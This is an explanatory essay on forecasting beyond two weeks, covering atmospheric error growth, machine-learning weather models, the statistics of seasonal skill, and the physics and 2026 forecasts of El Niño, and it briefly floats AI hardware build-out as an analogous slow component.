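# Slow components and forecasts beyond two weeks: El Niño, the Madden–Julian oscillation, the stratosphere, and AI's physical build-out

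## The two-week limit and what can still be forecast beyond it

A weather forecast describes the atmosphere at a particular place and time, such as rain in Chicago next Thursday. Such forecasts are useful for about ten days and lose their value within roughly two weeks, because small errors in the description of today's atmosphere grow until the forecast is no closer to the real weather than a random day from the same season would be. Weather services still issue outlooks for the third and fourth week ahead and for whole seasons, but these give averages and odds, such as whether the coming winter is likely to be wetter than normal. They rely on parts of the climate system that change slowly and make certain kinds of weather more likely for weeks or months. The leading example is El Niño, an irregular warming of the tropical Pacific Ocean.

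The target of a forecast is the quantity being predicted. A slow component is a part of the system that influences the target but changes much more slowly. The lead time is the time between issuing a forecast and the period it describes.

Artificial intelligence may also have slow components that help with forecasting. Chip factories, data centers and power connections take years to build, and AI progress depends in part on compute, the processing capacity that companies use to develop and run their models. Knowing what is already under construction might therefore improve forecasts of AI one to five years ahead, much as knowing the state of the ocean improves a seasonal outlook. This is only a conjecture. Meteorology is a good place to learn how to test it, since forecasters have spent half a century finding out which slow components help, by how much, and when they do not.

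### How forecast errors grow

A numerical forecast starts from an estimate of the present state of the atmosphere, called the initial condition, and steps the equations of motion forward in time. The estimate is never exact. Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist who founded the study of atmospheric predictability, explained in the conference paper *Climatic Predictability* (1975) that two nearly identical states of the atmosphere eventually evolve into widely different ones. If observations cannot show which one is true, nobody can know which future will follow. The main cause of this divergence is advection, the transport of heat, moisture and momentum by the wind. In simple models small errors doubled about every four days, and in the larger global models of the time they doubled every two to four days.

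Forecast errors stop growing, or saturate, when they are on average as large as the difference between two weather maps picked at random from the same season. *Predictability of Weather and Climate* (Krishnamurthy, 2019) puts the saturation value at √2 times the standard deviation of the weather. Always predicting the long-term average gives a typical error of one standard deviation, so a detailed forecast becomes worse than the average well before its error saturates. If the forecast varies as much as the real weather (standard deviation σ) and correlates with it at r, its mean squared error is 2σ²(1 − r). This equals σ², the mean squared error of always predicting the average, when r is 0.5.

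Meteorologists usually apply a slightly stricter threshold of 0.6 to the correlation between forecast and observed anomalies (departures from normal for the place and time of year). According to *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2018), the best global forecasts are useful by that measure for about ten days, up from seven days thirty years earlier.

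If errors doubled every three days at every size, more accurate initial conditions could extend forecasts without a fixed limit. A tenfold improvement in accuracy would add ten days, because the errors would need 3.3 more doublings to reach the same size, and another tenfold improvement would add ten more. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, Lorenz (1969) argued that the atmosphere does not work this way, because errors grow faster in small motions than in large ones. He also argued that some fluids that obey deterministic laws are in practice indistinguishable from ones that do not. An error in a single thunderstorm reaches its full size within a fraction of a day and then disturbs the larger circulation around it. In his 1975 paper, Lorenz estimated that errors starting only in the small scales produce large-scale errors of about one degree and one metre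 per second after a day or so. These then double every three days, just as errors present in the large scales from the start would.

A scaling argument shows why this leads to a finite limit. Suppose the energy of the wind falls with wavenumber k (the inverse of eddy size) as k to the power −p. The time an eddy takes to turn over, which is roughly the time an error takes to spread to eddies twice as large, then varies as k to the power (p − 3)/2. For p = 5/3, the value for ordinary turbulence, each step takes 0.63 times as long as the same step for eddies twice the size. The total time is therefore 1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …, or about 2.7, times the length of the slowest step, which is the last. If that step took five days (a figure chosen only for illustration), an error in arbitrarily small eddies would reach the largest scale in about 13.5 days, and better instruments could never extend the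 forecast beyond that. At p = 3 every step takes equally long, so the sum grows without bound and predictability has no finite limit.

Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014), in *The real butterfly effect*, argue that Lorenz meant this finite barrier by the butterfly effect, rather than ordinary sensitivity to initial conditions. A known weakness of Lorenz's 1969 model is that it combines equations for two-dimensional flow with a 5/3-type energy spectrum. Rotunno and Snyder (2008) started from this objection in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*.

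The two-week figure is older than the theory. In 1966, a planning group led by Jule Charney found that errors doubled in five days in an early global model, and extrapolating from that gave a limit of about two weeks. Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. Krishnamurthy cites 2.4 days from European forecasts of 1980–81 and finds 2.0 days in a current American model. Forecasts still improved, largely because the errors in the initial conditions shrank.

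Zhang and colleagues made the most direct recent estimate of the limit. They ran the 9-kilometre global model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts in groups of ten forecasts, from three start dates in December 2015 and three in June 2016. In one set of runs, the starting states differed by as much as present-day uncertainty about the atmosphere. In the other, the differences were a tenth as large, probably smaller than any future observing network will achieve. Forecasts in the first set differed as much as randomly chosen weather states after 10 to 12 days, and those in the second after 14 to 15. Cutting the initial errors tenfold therefore added three to five days, whereas it would have added ten if errors doubled steadily every three days. Errors saturated sooner for smaller features, in under three days at scales below 200 kilometres and in under ten days at scales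 below 1,000 kilometres.

The growth of error in these runs fitted a simple equation:

dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε)

Here ε is the error as a fraction of its saturation value, α is the growth rate set by large weather systems, and β is the rate at which thunderstorms and other small motions feed new error upward. If β were zero, a perfect start would stay perfect. With β above zero, integrating from ε = 0 gives the time needed to reach any error level as

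t = ln[(αε + β) / (β(1 − ε))] / (α + β)

and this is finite even though the forecast began without error. When Zhang and colleagues set the starting error in their fitted equation to one ten-billionth, the curve barely moved from the one for their nearly perfect forecasts.

Their estimate assumes a perfect model, because they treat each run as reality when judging the others. A single pair of runs with an American model at 3-kilometre resolution showed similar growth, which is some reassurance. Žagar and Szunyogh questioned both the method and the experiments, and *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020) documents the exchange.

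### The challenge from machine-learning models

A more serious challenge has come from AI weather models, which learn from about forty years of past weather how to step the atmosphere forward, instead of solving the equations of motion. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, took one such model, GraphCast, and looked for the initial condition that would have given the best forecast from each of 732 start times in 2020. They ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, adjusted the initial condition to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The average error at ten days fell by 86%. In a smaller set of runs, fitted over 32 days, the correlation between forecast and actual pressure patterns in the middle atmosphere stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days.

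Nobody could have made these forecasts in real time, because the procedure requires knowing the weather that followed. Vonich and Hakim leave open whether anyone can find such initial conditions without that knowledge. Some of the improvement is also specific to GraphCast rather than a property of the atmosphere. When they fed the same initial conditions to a different model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

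They suggest that small-scale errors may affect the large scales only weakly, which would make the traditional two-week limit too short. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the behaviour of AI models to their training data. Those data leave out the fast, small motions through which errors spread to larger scales, so the models learn the average effect of those motions but not the error growth. Pangu-Weather has versions with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. In the one-hour version, tiny errors grew rapidly, approaching the behaviour of a physics-based model, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour version. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four newer AI models that produce probabilistic forecasts also fail to reproduce the rapid early error growth.

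Slow error growth inside an AI model is therefore weak evidence about error growth in the atmosphere. The theoretical limit may lie somewhat beyond two weeks, particularly for the largest patterns. For forecasters working without hindsight, two weeks is still a fair estimate of how far ahead they can predict daily weather in detail.

### Two kinds of predictability

In his 1975 paper, Lorenz also asked what can still be predicted once the day-to-day sequence of weather cannot. He distinguished two kinds of climatic prediction. The first is for a particular period, such as whether next winter will be colder than normal. The second describes how the statistics of the weather would differ under a stated condition, whatever the date. Lorenz's example was the climate that would accompany a doubling of carbon dioxide, which can be described without predicting whether the doubling will happen.

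The distinction matters for seasonal forecasting because an outlook combines two problems. The first is predicting the particular sequence of weather that follows from today's state, and errors in the initial condition limit this to about two weeks. The second is predicting how the odds shift across the range of possible weather when the sea surface is unusually warm. Forecasters can do this usefully as far ahead as the sea surface can be predicted, by issuing the average weather for that state of the ocean instead of the average for all years. Lorenz noted that if the sea surface changes slowly enough, predicting it can be as simple as assuming that it stays the same.

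Usage has since broadened a little. *Climate Predictability* (Straus, 2007), a set of lectures, applies "predictability of the second kind" to seasonal means in general. In Lorenz's terms, only the response to a given ocean state is of the second kind, and forecasting the ocean is of the first. The distinction is useful because a seasonal forecast can fail either when the ocean doesn't do what the forecaster expected or when the weather hardly responds to it.

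Lorenz worried most about determining how the weather responds to the ocean. Winter weather varies far more from year to year under the same ocean conditions than average winter weather varies between different ocean conditions, so a few winters of each can easily give the wrong impression. He doubted that there were enough observations at the time to settle the matter, and thought that settling it with models would probably take too much computing.

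### Experiments with the ocean held fixed

A few years later Charney and Jagadish Shukla found a less demanding method. They ran a global model four times from the middle of June to the end of July, with slightly different initial conditions and identical sea surface temperatures, and compared only the July averages. By July the four simulated atmospheres no longer resembled one another. Because the ocean was the same in each run, any differences among the four averages had to come from the atmosphere's own instability. Charney and Shukla compared these differences with the year-to-year differences among ten real Julys, 1966 to 1975, when the ocean did vary.

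In the middle latitudes, unstable weather alone produced about as much variation in simulated July rainfall and pressure as is observed, which leaves little for the ocean to explain. In the tropics, the simulated variation fell far short of the observed. Charney and Shukla (1981), in *Predictability of monsoons*, concluded that much of the missing variation probably comes from slow changes in sea temperature, soil moisture and the reflectivity of the land. That inference would be wrong if the model produced too little tropical variability of its own, and it rests on only four runs, which is a very small sample.

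Straus's lectures give the physical reasons for the contrast. Warm air can hold more water vapour than cool air, and the amount rises more steeply as temperature increases. By the standard formula, one extra degree raises the saturation pressure of water vapour by about 2.2 hectopascals at 28 °C, but by only 0.8 at 10 °C. The same ocean anomaly therefore adds much more moisture to the air in the tropics, and this moisture releases heat where it condenses. The tropics also lack the strong temperature contrasts that feed mid-latitude storms, so less noise obscures the signal. Tropical thunderstorms are violent but brief, and a season's rainfall is the sum of many of them.

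Shukla (1998), in *Predictability in the Midst of Chaos*, varied the ocean and the atmosphere separately. He chose two winters with opposite conditions in the tropical Pacific, 1982–83 and 1988–89. He started a global model from the mid-December atmosphere of each winter and used the sea temperatures of either the same winter or the other one. He ran each of the four combinations five times, for more than 100 days each time.

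Over the central and eastern tropical Pacific, the starting atmosphere soon stopped mattering. In runs with the same ocean, rainfall converged within one to three days and upper-level winds within five to seven, whereas slightly different states in a chaotic system diverge. The middle latitudes generally did not show this convergence, but Shukla found an exception over the North Pacific and North America. The simulated winter pressure pattern there correlated with the observed one at 0.91 for 1983 and 0.84 for 1989, and the swapped runs gave nearly the same maps.

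He also reported a true forecast, in which a model run in the summer of 1997 predicted the following winter's pressure pattern over the same region with a correlation of 0.81. The correlation rose to 0.93 when the model was given the sea temperatures that actually occurred, so the difference was due to errors in the ocean forecast.

These numbers make seasonal forecasting look better than it is. Shukla picked two extreme winters and, for the rainfall and wind plots, the area where those winters differed most. The 1997–98 forecast was for one of the largest El Niño events on record. He stated that predictability outside the tropics is high only when the tropical ocean is far from normal. The correlations also compare maps within a single winter, so they do not measure how often a forecast would be right over many ordinary years.

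In *Long-range predictability in the tropics*, Thomas Reichler and John Roads (2003) simulated 22 winters, 1979 to 2000, for fourteen weeks each. They gave the model a correct initial atmosphere over an average ocean, a correct ocean under an atmosphere from an unrelated simulation, or both correct. One run of the model again stood in for reality, so the results are upper limits on predictability. Initial conditions mattered most to tropical forecasts for the first three weeks, and the ocean became more important only after that, which the paper describes as somewhat surprising. Until the fourth week, it also made no difference whether the model received the actual sea temperatures or the starting anomaly carried forward unchanged.

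Shukla's figure of five to seven days conflicts less with Reichler and Roads's results than it appears to, because it comes from an area directly above the strongest ocean anomalies. Reichler and Roads considered the whole tropics and found the response slowest far from the main source of heating. Over Indonesia, most of the predictability came from the persistence of the large-scale winds, which may sustain the storms that drive them. Forecasts three or four weeks ahead therefore need a good description of the atmosphere as well as the ocean.

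### Why averages are easier to forecast

A little arithmetic shows how a weak influence can produce a useful forecast. Let X be the anomaly of some weekly value, such as rainfall in one region, and let

X = S + N

where S is the part that comes from a slow component and N is fast weather that nobody can predict at the lead time in question. If S and N are independent, their variances add up to the variance of X. The National Academies' *Next Generation Earth System Prediction* (2016), a review of forecasting from two weeks to a year ahead, makes the same split and uses the slow share of the variance, var S / var X, as a measure of potential predictability. This share also serves as a measure of coupling, the strength with which the slow component moves the target.

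Suppose forecasters know today's S exactly, and its correlation with its own future value fades as exp(−t/τ), where τ is its memory. The best correlation between forecast and outcome at lead time t is then

r = exp(−t/τ) · √(var S / var X)

The first factor is persistence and the second is coupling. If either is near zero, so is the forecast.

Suppose X has a variance of 1, S contributes 20% of it, and the memory is 13 weeks. For one particular week three weeks ahead, the correlation between forecast and outcome is √0.2 × exp(−3/13) = 0.447 × 0.794 = 0.355. Squaring this shows that the forecast accounts for 13% of the variance, which is too little for most decisions.

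If the noise N is independent from week to week, averaging over the next 13 weeks divides its variance by 13, from 0.8 to 0.062. The variance of the slow part S falls only from 0.2 to 0.147, because S is strongly correlated between neighbouring weeks. The factor of 0.737 is the average of exp(−|i − j|/13) over all pairs of weeks i and j. Today's S has a correlation of 0.708 with the mean of S over those 13 weeks, which is the average of exp(−k/13) for k from 1 to 13 (0.608) divided by √0.737.

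| | One week, three weeks ahead | Mean of the next 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the slow part | 0.200 | 0.147 |
| Variance of the fast part | 0.800 | 0.062 |
| Slow share of the total | 20% | 71% |
| Correlation of today's S with the target's S | 0.794 | 0.708 |
| Correlation of forecast with outcome | 0.355 | 0.595 |

Persistence is slightly worse for the seasonal mean than for the single week, since the season reaches further into the future. The whole gain comes from averaging, which increases the slow component's share. Within the 13 weeks, the correlation for an individual week falls from 0.41 in the first to 0.16 in the last, so the forecast of the mean is better than the forecast of any single week in it. The two-week limit still holds, and a farmer who wants to know which week will be dry learns no more than before. The seasonal mean also varies less, with a standard deviation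 less than half that of a single week.

Real noise averages out less well because some of it persists from week to week. Straus points to stalled pressure systems and shifts of the jet stream, some of which last nearly a season. If N had a correlation of 0.3 between neighbouring weeks, fading geometrically over longer gaps, the 0.595 would drop to about 0.54. Imperfect knowledge of S would reduce it further.

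### Skill and the baseline

A correlation does not yet show that a forecast is worth having, because there is always something simpler to use in its place. For weather the simple alternative, or baseline, is the long-term average. For AI it is the extrapolated trend. Skill is the improvement over the baseline:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of the baseline)

A perfect forecast scores 1, one no better than the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. If errors are squared and the forecast is properly scaled, skill equals the square of the correlation, so the two forecasts in the example score 0.13 and 0.35.

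Almost any forecast can look impressive if it is compared with a weak enough baseline. Lorenz pointed out, for example, that if forecasts are measured against averages over many thousands of years, a forecaster can do very well a century ahead just by predicting that the next ice age will not have begun.

Long-range outlooks usually give probabilities for three categories (below, near and above normal), with boundaries set so that each category is equally likely in the long run. Forecasters usually measure the skill of these outlooks with the ranked probability skill score (RPSS). The error of one forecast is the sum of two squared differences, one for each boundary. Each difference is the forecast probability that the outcome will fall below the boundary, minus 1 if it did or 0 if it did not. The RPSS applies the skill formula to the average error over many forecasts, using a baseline that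 gives each category a probability of one third.

Suppose an outlook gives a 20% chance of a season with below-normal rainfall, 30% near normal and 50% above normal. Its error is 0.2² + 0.5² = 0.29 if the season is near or above normal, and 0.8² + 0.5² = 0.89 if it is below normal. When the stated probabilities are correct, the average error is 0.8 × 0.29 + 0.2 × 0.89 = 0.41. The baseline's error is 0.556 for either outer category and 0.222 for the middle one, which averages 0.456 when weighted by the same probabilities. The RPSS is therefore 1 − 0.41/0.456, or 0.10. A forecast that correctly raises the chance of a wet season from one in three to one in two scores only a tenth of the possible maximum, and actual outlooks for the third and fourth week have little skill even by this standard.

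### Four questions for any slow component

The arithmetic suggests what to ask of any slow component, in the ocean or in the AI industry.

1. Do forecasters know its present state? The formula assumed exact knowledge of today's S. A slow component that nobody measures, or that its owners keep secret, is no help however strong its influence.
2. Does it persist, or can forecasters predict it? A memory much shorter than the lead time leaves nothing to work with, unless the component develops in a regular way that forecasters can follow.
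3. How strong is its coupling to the target? Persistence is often obvious and coupling seldom is. Charney and Shukla's middle latitudes lay under the same slowly changing ocean conditions as the tropics and gained little from them.
4. Does using it beat the baseline? A component can pass on the first three counts and still add nothing, if the simple forecast already contains its effect. A long-term average leaves out whatever is unusual about this year's ocean. An extrapolated AI trend is a tougher opponent, because the factories and data centers of recent years have already helped to shape it.

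## El Niño: months of warning from the Pacific Ocean

El Niño is the best understood of the slow components that weather forecasters use. They have to predict the temperature of the tropical Pacific some months ahead, then work out how it will change the weather elsewhere. Temperature forecasts made from June onwards have become fairly reliable, as the very strong event of 2026 illustrates. Predicting the effect on distant weather is harder, and the standard example is southern California's dry winter of 2015–16.

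### How an El Niño grows and ends

In an ordinary year the trade winds blow westward along the equator and push warm surface water towards Indonesia. The sea there is about half a metre higher than off Ecuador, and the warm upper layer is more than 100 metres deep, compared with a few tens of metres in the east. The thermocline, the boundary between this layer and the cold water beneath it, lies so close to the surface off South America that the water welling up there is cold. Thunderstorms form over the warm west, and the air rising in them draws more surface air westward, which keeps the trade winds blowing.

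The trade winds and the temperature contrast reinforce each other, so a small disturbance can grow. The trade winds may weaken for a few weeks, perhaps during a burst of westerly wind linked to the Madden–Julian oscillation, a travelling band of tropical storms. Some of the warm water piled up in the west then moves east as a Kelvin wave, a broad pulse that pushes the thermocline down as it passes. At 2.5 metres per second, the pulse crosses 15,000 kilometres of ocean in about ten weeks. The water welling up in the east now comes from a thicker warm layer, so the surface warms. Storms shift east with the warm water, the trade winds weaken further, and more warm water moves east. The meteorologist Jacob Bjerknes described this feedback in 1969.

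Heat stored below the surface of the Pacific can affect conditions at the surface months later. The upper 300 metres of the equatorial Pacific hold the most heat before an El Niño and in its early stages, according to Climate Prediction Center's *ENSO* (2026), a weekly briefing from the El Niño forecasters at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). In the 2026 event, unusual warmth began building below the surface in mid-December 2025. The surface stayed cooler than normal across most of the equatorial Pacific until the end of February, and El Niño conditions did not develop until May. Three warm Kelvin waves formed between January and June, according to Análisis' *El Niño* (2026), an Argentine news report on the bulletin of an international El Niño research centre.

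An El Niño also drains the heat that feeds it, because warm water gradually flows away from the equator towards higher latitudes while the trade winds are weak. The thermocline rises, cold water can again reach the surface in the east, and the trade winds recover. The cooling often overshoots and produces La Niña, the opposite state, with a cold eastern Pacific and strong trade winds. Scientists call the whole cycle, including the accompanying swings in air pressure, the El Niño–Southern Oscillation, or ENSO.

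Fei-Fei Jin (1997) put the cycle into two equations in *An Equatorial Ocean Recharge Paradigm for ENSO*. A simplified version is

dT/dt = −εT + ωh

dh/dt = −εh − ωT

where T is the surface temperature anomaly in the eastern Pacific and h is the anomaly in the heat stored along the equator, scaled to the same units. Stored heat warms the surface, a warm surface drains the stored heat through its effect on the winds, and both anomalies fade at the rate ε. Starting from today's values T₀ and h₀, the solution is

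T(t) = e^(−εt) (T₀ cos ωt + h₀ sin ωt)

If a full cycle takes four years, ωt advances by 7.5 degrees a month. For a forecast three months ahead, today's surface temperature has a weight of 0.92 and the stored heat 0.38, before damping. At six months the weights are equal. At twelve months the surface temperature has a weight of zero, so the forecast depends only on the stored heat. Assuming that today's surface anomaly will last therefore works for forecasts a season ahead, but not a year ahead. The real cycle is much less regular, with events every two to seven years, because random winds disturb it.

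### Two versions of the index

Forecasters measure El Niño with the Niño-3.4 index, the average sea surface temperature anomaly in a box from 5°N to 5°S and from 170°W to 120°W. NOAA calculates the anomaly relative to the 1991–2020 average. An anomaly of at least 0.5 °C marks El Niño conditions, although forecasters also look for matching changes in the winds and rainfall.

As NOAA Coral Reef Watch's *El Niño-Southern Oscillation (ENSO) Conditions and Alerts* (2026) records, NOAA switched to a relative version of the index on 1 February 2026:

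relative index = k × (Niño-3.4 anomaly − average anomaly of the tropical oceans from 20°N to 20°S)

The factor k makes the relative index vary as much as the traditional one. NOAA calls an event very strong when the three-month average of the relative index reaches 2.0 °C.

The subtraction removes the general warming of the tropics, which would otherwise make recent events look stronger than older ones. It also makes physical sense, because tropical storms gather where the sea is warmer than in the rest of the tropics. For August to October 2026, the traditional index averaged 2.46 °C, compared with 2.04 °C in the same months of 1997. On the relative index, 1997 was higher, at 2.07 °C compared with 1.97 °C in 2026. These figures come from The Watchers' *El Niño reaches 2.0°C on NOAA's index* (2026), a news report based on NOAA's data tables. Mixing the two scales has caused much of the confusion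 in press coverage of the 2026 event.

### Why forecasts made in spring do worse

Forecasts made between February and May are less accurate than those made between June and December, a pattern meteorologists call the spring predictability barrier. Around March and April, the eastern Pacific is at its warmest for the year and the trade winds there are weak, so the feedback between wind and sea temperature is weak and anomalies are usually small. Over the following months the feedback strengthens and amplifies some of them. A forecaster in February has to predict which anomalies will grow, and that may depend on wind bursts that nobody can foresee. By July the growth is usually under way and much easier to project. According to *ENSO Forecast* (2025), a monthly summary from the International Research Institute for Climate and Society at Columbia University, events typically develop between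 April and June, peak between October and February, and last nine to twelve months.

The 2026 experimental forecasts from NOAA's Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL) showed the barrier. Each month the laboratory runs its model 30 times from slightly different starting states, and the spread among the runs indicates how much unpredictable weather could still change the outcome. In GFDL's *May 2026 El Niño Predictions* (2026), the spread was large and the strength of the coming event was uncertain. One month later, in GFDL's *Experimental Seasonal Forecasts* (2026), the spread had shrunk and all 30 runs peaked above 2 °C on the relative index.

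### How accurate the forecasts have been

In *Skill of Real-Time Seasonal ENSO Model Predictions during 2002–11* (2012), Anthony Barnston and colleagues examined the forecasts that 20 models issued in real time over nine years. At a lead time of six months, the correlation between the forecast and observed Niño-3.4 index was only about 0.4 (16% of the variance), compared with about 0.65 (42%) for retrospective forecasts over 1981–2010. Barnston and colleagues thought the correlation was lower mainly because 2002–11 had few of the large, long-lasting events that models predict best. Forecast skill measured in one decade is therefore a poor guide to skill in the next.

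Twelve of those models were dynamical, meaning they solve equations for the motion of the ocean and usually the atmosphere, and eight were statistical, meaning they project forward from relationships in past data. The dynamical models did slightly better on average, most clearly in forecasts that started just before the middle of the year. *Real-time ENSO forecast skill evaluated over the last two decades* (Muhammad Azhar Ehsan and colleagues, 2024), the most recent broad evaluation of real-time forecasts, assessed 247 monthly rounds issued from 2002 to 2022. The dynamical models again outperformed the statistical ones, with the largest gap in forecasts that crossed the spring barrier.

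Machine learning appeared to extend the range considerably. Reliable observations cover only a few dozen El Niños, so Yoo-Geun Ham, Jeong-Hwan Kim and Jing-Jia Luo (2019), in *Deep learning for multi-year ENSO forecasts*, first trained a neural network on thousands of years of simulated climate and then adjusted it using historical data up to 1973. Tested on 1984–2017, its forecasts had a correlation above 0.5 with the observed index (a skill above 0.25) for lead times up to 17 months.

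In *Explainable El Niño predictability from climate mode interactions* (2024), Sen Zhao and colleagues extended Jin's two equations to include seasonal changes in the feedback and the influence of slow patterns in other oceans. Their model produced useful forecasts 16 to 18 months ahead, about as far as the best neural networks. The result suggests that much of the long-range skill comes from heat storage and links between oceans, which a fairly small set of equations can represent.

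These longer ranges come from retrospective tests, in which researchers design the model already knowing what happened. Barnston's real-time figures are a better guide to what a user would have received. The *Forecast Forum* (2026) of NOAA's Climate Prediction Center presents the output of several models alongside the official outlook. It tells users to expect "only modest skill", even in the middle of one of the strongest events on record.

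### The forecasts for 2026

In December 2025 the Pacific was in a weak La Niña, and NOAA expected a return to neutral conditions early in 2026. The models that IRI combines put the chance of El Niño at no more than 38% for any season up to August–October 2026. IRI's *ENSO Forecast* (2026) reports that by February the models' odds had risen to around 60% for May–July and later seasons.

NOAA's odds also started near 60%. In March its forecasters gave a 62% chance of El Niño by June–August and a one-in-three chance that it would be strong by the end of the year, according to Climate Centre's *Odds shorten on El Niño starting later this year* (2026). In April the Climate Prediction Center (2026) put the chance of onset by May–July at 61%. On 14 May its *El Niño/Southern Oscillation (ENSO) Diagnostic Discussion* (2026) raised that to 82%. The latest weekly surface temperature anomaly was only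 0.4 °C, but the heat below the surface had increased for six months in a row. Forecasters were much less sure how strong the event would be, and gave no strength category more than a 37% chance. They wrote that in the strongest past events the ocean and atmosphere had been closely coupled through the summer, which had yet to happen in 2026.

A model from the Center for Climatic Research (CCR) at the University of Wisconsin gave a more confident forecast before the barrier had passed. In April, it predicted that the Niño-3.4 index would peak near 2.8 °C around December, with a more than 80% chance of exceeding 2 °C. The traditional index passed 2.8 °C in September. The forecast was impressive, but one success cannot establish that a model is reliable.

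El Niño conditions developed in May, and NOAA declared the event in June. University of Miami's *June 2026 ENSO update* (2026) reports that NOAA then put the chance of a very strong event in October–December at 62%. In July this rose to 81%. The table in the Climate Prediction Center's *Official NOAA CPC ENSO Strength Probabilities* (2026) shows that 81% was the chance of a relative index of 2.0 °C or more in October–December. Several past events had passed 2.0 °C, so this was not the chance of a record. IBTimes UK's *NOAA and WMO Are Sounding the Alarm on El Niño 2026* (2026) compared the 81% with a 10% estimate from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) five months earlier, as if both were chances of the same thing. The WMO figure was the chance of any El Niño in March–May.

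Three seasons in the July table can now be compared with the outcome. Forecasters gave a 73% chance to an index between 1.0 and 1.5 °C in June–August, and it was 1.36 °C. They gave a 57% chance to 1.5 to 2.0 °C in July–September, and it was 1.69 °C. For August–October, they gave a 48% chance to 2.0 °C or more and 42% to 1.5 to 2.0 °C, and the provisional value was 1.97 °C. These results are encouraging, but they aren't strong evidence because the seasons overlap and belong to one event.

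### Why the odds of a record fell

From September, NOAA also published the chance of a historic event, which it defined as a three-month relative index of at least 2.5 °C. It put the chance for October–December at 75% in September and 83% on 8 October. On 12 November the Climate Prediction Center cut this to about 60%, although it also reported that the Niño-3.4 index had risen from 2.1 to 2.5 °C since the previous discussion. These two index values are more likely monthly averages for September and October than weekly readings, because the August value of 1.8 °C in NOAA's preceding bulletin came from its file of monthly values. Press accounts often treated the two values as weekly.

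NOAA gave no reason for the cut. *El Niño sigue creciendo y la NOAA advierte que podría romper récords* (2026), from the Argentine newspaper Diario Huarpe, describes the cut as a lower estimate of the peak rather than a sign that El Niño had begun to weaken. That reading fits the rest of NOAA's text. The Watchers' comparison with earlier events shows how much El Niño still had to grow.

| Event (relative index, °C) | Jun–Aug | Jul–Sep | Aug–Oct | Peak | Rise from Aug–Oct to peak |
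|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982–83 | 0.89 | 1.14 | 1.64 | 2.40 | 0.76 |
| 1997–98 | 1.50 | 1.84 | 2.07 | 2.28 | 0.21 |
| 2015–16 | 1.27 | 1.54 | 1.80 | 2.25 | 0.45 |
| 2026 | 1.36 | 1.69 | 1.97 | not yet known | not yet known |

The index had to rise by 0.53 °C from its August–October value to reach 2.5 °C, and it rose that much in only one of the three earlier events. An index between 2.40 and 2.5 °C would exceed the old record but stay below NOAA's threshold.

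The event was further from 2.5 °C than the monthly figures suggest. The August, September and October values average 2.13 °C, but the official three-month index was 1.97 °C, probably because NOAA calculates it from a different set of sea temperature data. If that 0.16 °C gap persisted, the monthly values for November and December would have to average about 2.74 °C for the official October–December index to reach 2.5 °C. The weekly readings were 2.3 °C in early November and 2.4 °C in the Climate Prediction Center's 30 November briefing.

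The same briefing also shows that the warm anomaly in the upper 300 metres of the ocean had been shrinking since mid-October, as Jin's equations would suggest for an event nearing its peak. By 16 November, GFDL's model showed the event at or near its peak, according to a report by the Kyrgyz news agency 24.kg, *Эль-Ниньо может побить исторический рекорд* (2026). That run came after NOAA lowered its odds, so it supports the revision but cannot have caused it.

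Other models had overestimated the warming more clearly. WMO's *Global Seasonal Climate Update for September-October-November 2026* (2026), issued on 3 September, gave an average forecast of about 3.6 °C for that season on the traditional index. The observed values were 2.84 °C in September and 3.25 °C in October, according to Meteored's *Super El Niño* (2026), a report on IRI's November update. November would have had to reach 4.7 °C to match the forecast, but the weekly value at the start of the month was 3.3 °C. Forecasting centres define normal differently, but IRI says this changes the values by no more than about a quarter of a degree, and the forecast was probably too high by nearer half a degree.

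Forecast models can share the same error, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than WMO implied when it described their spread as narrow and a sign of high confidence. Keating (2026), in *'Simply staggering'*, reports that in early November 656 runs of 14 dynamical models still pointed to a peak of around 4 °C. IRI's mid-November average, which includes statistical models, was about 3.5 °C.

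WMO's *El Niño/La Niña Update (November 2026)* (2026), published on 1 December, gives El Niño a nearly 100% chance of lasting through January–March 2027 and an 80% chance for March–May. Forecasters had been right about the direction since late winter and about the rough size since June. Their autumn forecasts of the peak were off by a few tenths of a degree, which matters for whether the event sets a record but much less for the world's rainfall.

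### From the ocean to local weather

El Niño affects distant places because it moves tropical thunderstorms. The storms release heat high in the atmosphere, which sets up large, nearly stationary waves that bend the jet streams and the storm tracks along them. Meteorologists call this long-distance influence a teleconnection. Over North America in winter, El Niño tends to strengthen the jet stream across the south, which brings more storms to the southern United States and milder, drier weather to much of the north.

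Separating the slow part from the unpredictable noise also shows how much El Niño can change the odds of a wet winter. Suppose winter rainfall in some region follows a normal distribution, and the Niño-3.4 index accounts for either 10% or 20% of its variance (values chosen for illustration). "Wet" and "dry" mean the wettest and driest thirds of all winters.

| Share of rainfall variance due to El Niño | Index one standard deviation above normal | Index two standard deviations above normal |
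|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% wet, 22% dry | 58% wet, 13% dry |
| 20% | 51% wet, 16% dry | 70% wet, 7% dry |

The right-hand column corresponds roughly to the 2015–16 event. Even then, the chance of a dry winter is between one in fourteen and one in eight. A stronger El Niño shifts the whole distribution further but does not change the size of the unpredictable part.

Downtown Los Angeles received only about 250 millimetres of rain in the 2015–16 season, a third less than normal, even though El Niño peaked at 2.25 °C on the relative index, almost exactly as high as in 1997–98. The city had received about 790 millimetres, roughly twice its normal amount, in each of the El Niño seasons of 1982–83 and 1997–98. California was in its fourth year of severe drought, and NOAA's winter outlook had favoured wet conditions in the south, but many of the winter's storms reached the coast farther north, in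 Oregon and Washington.

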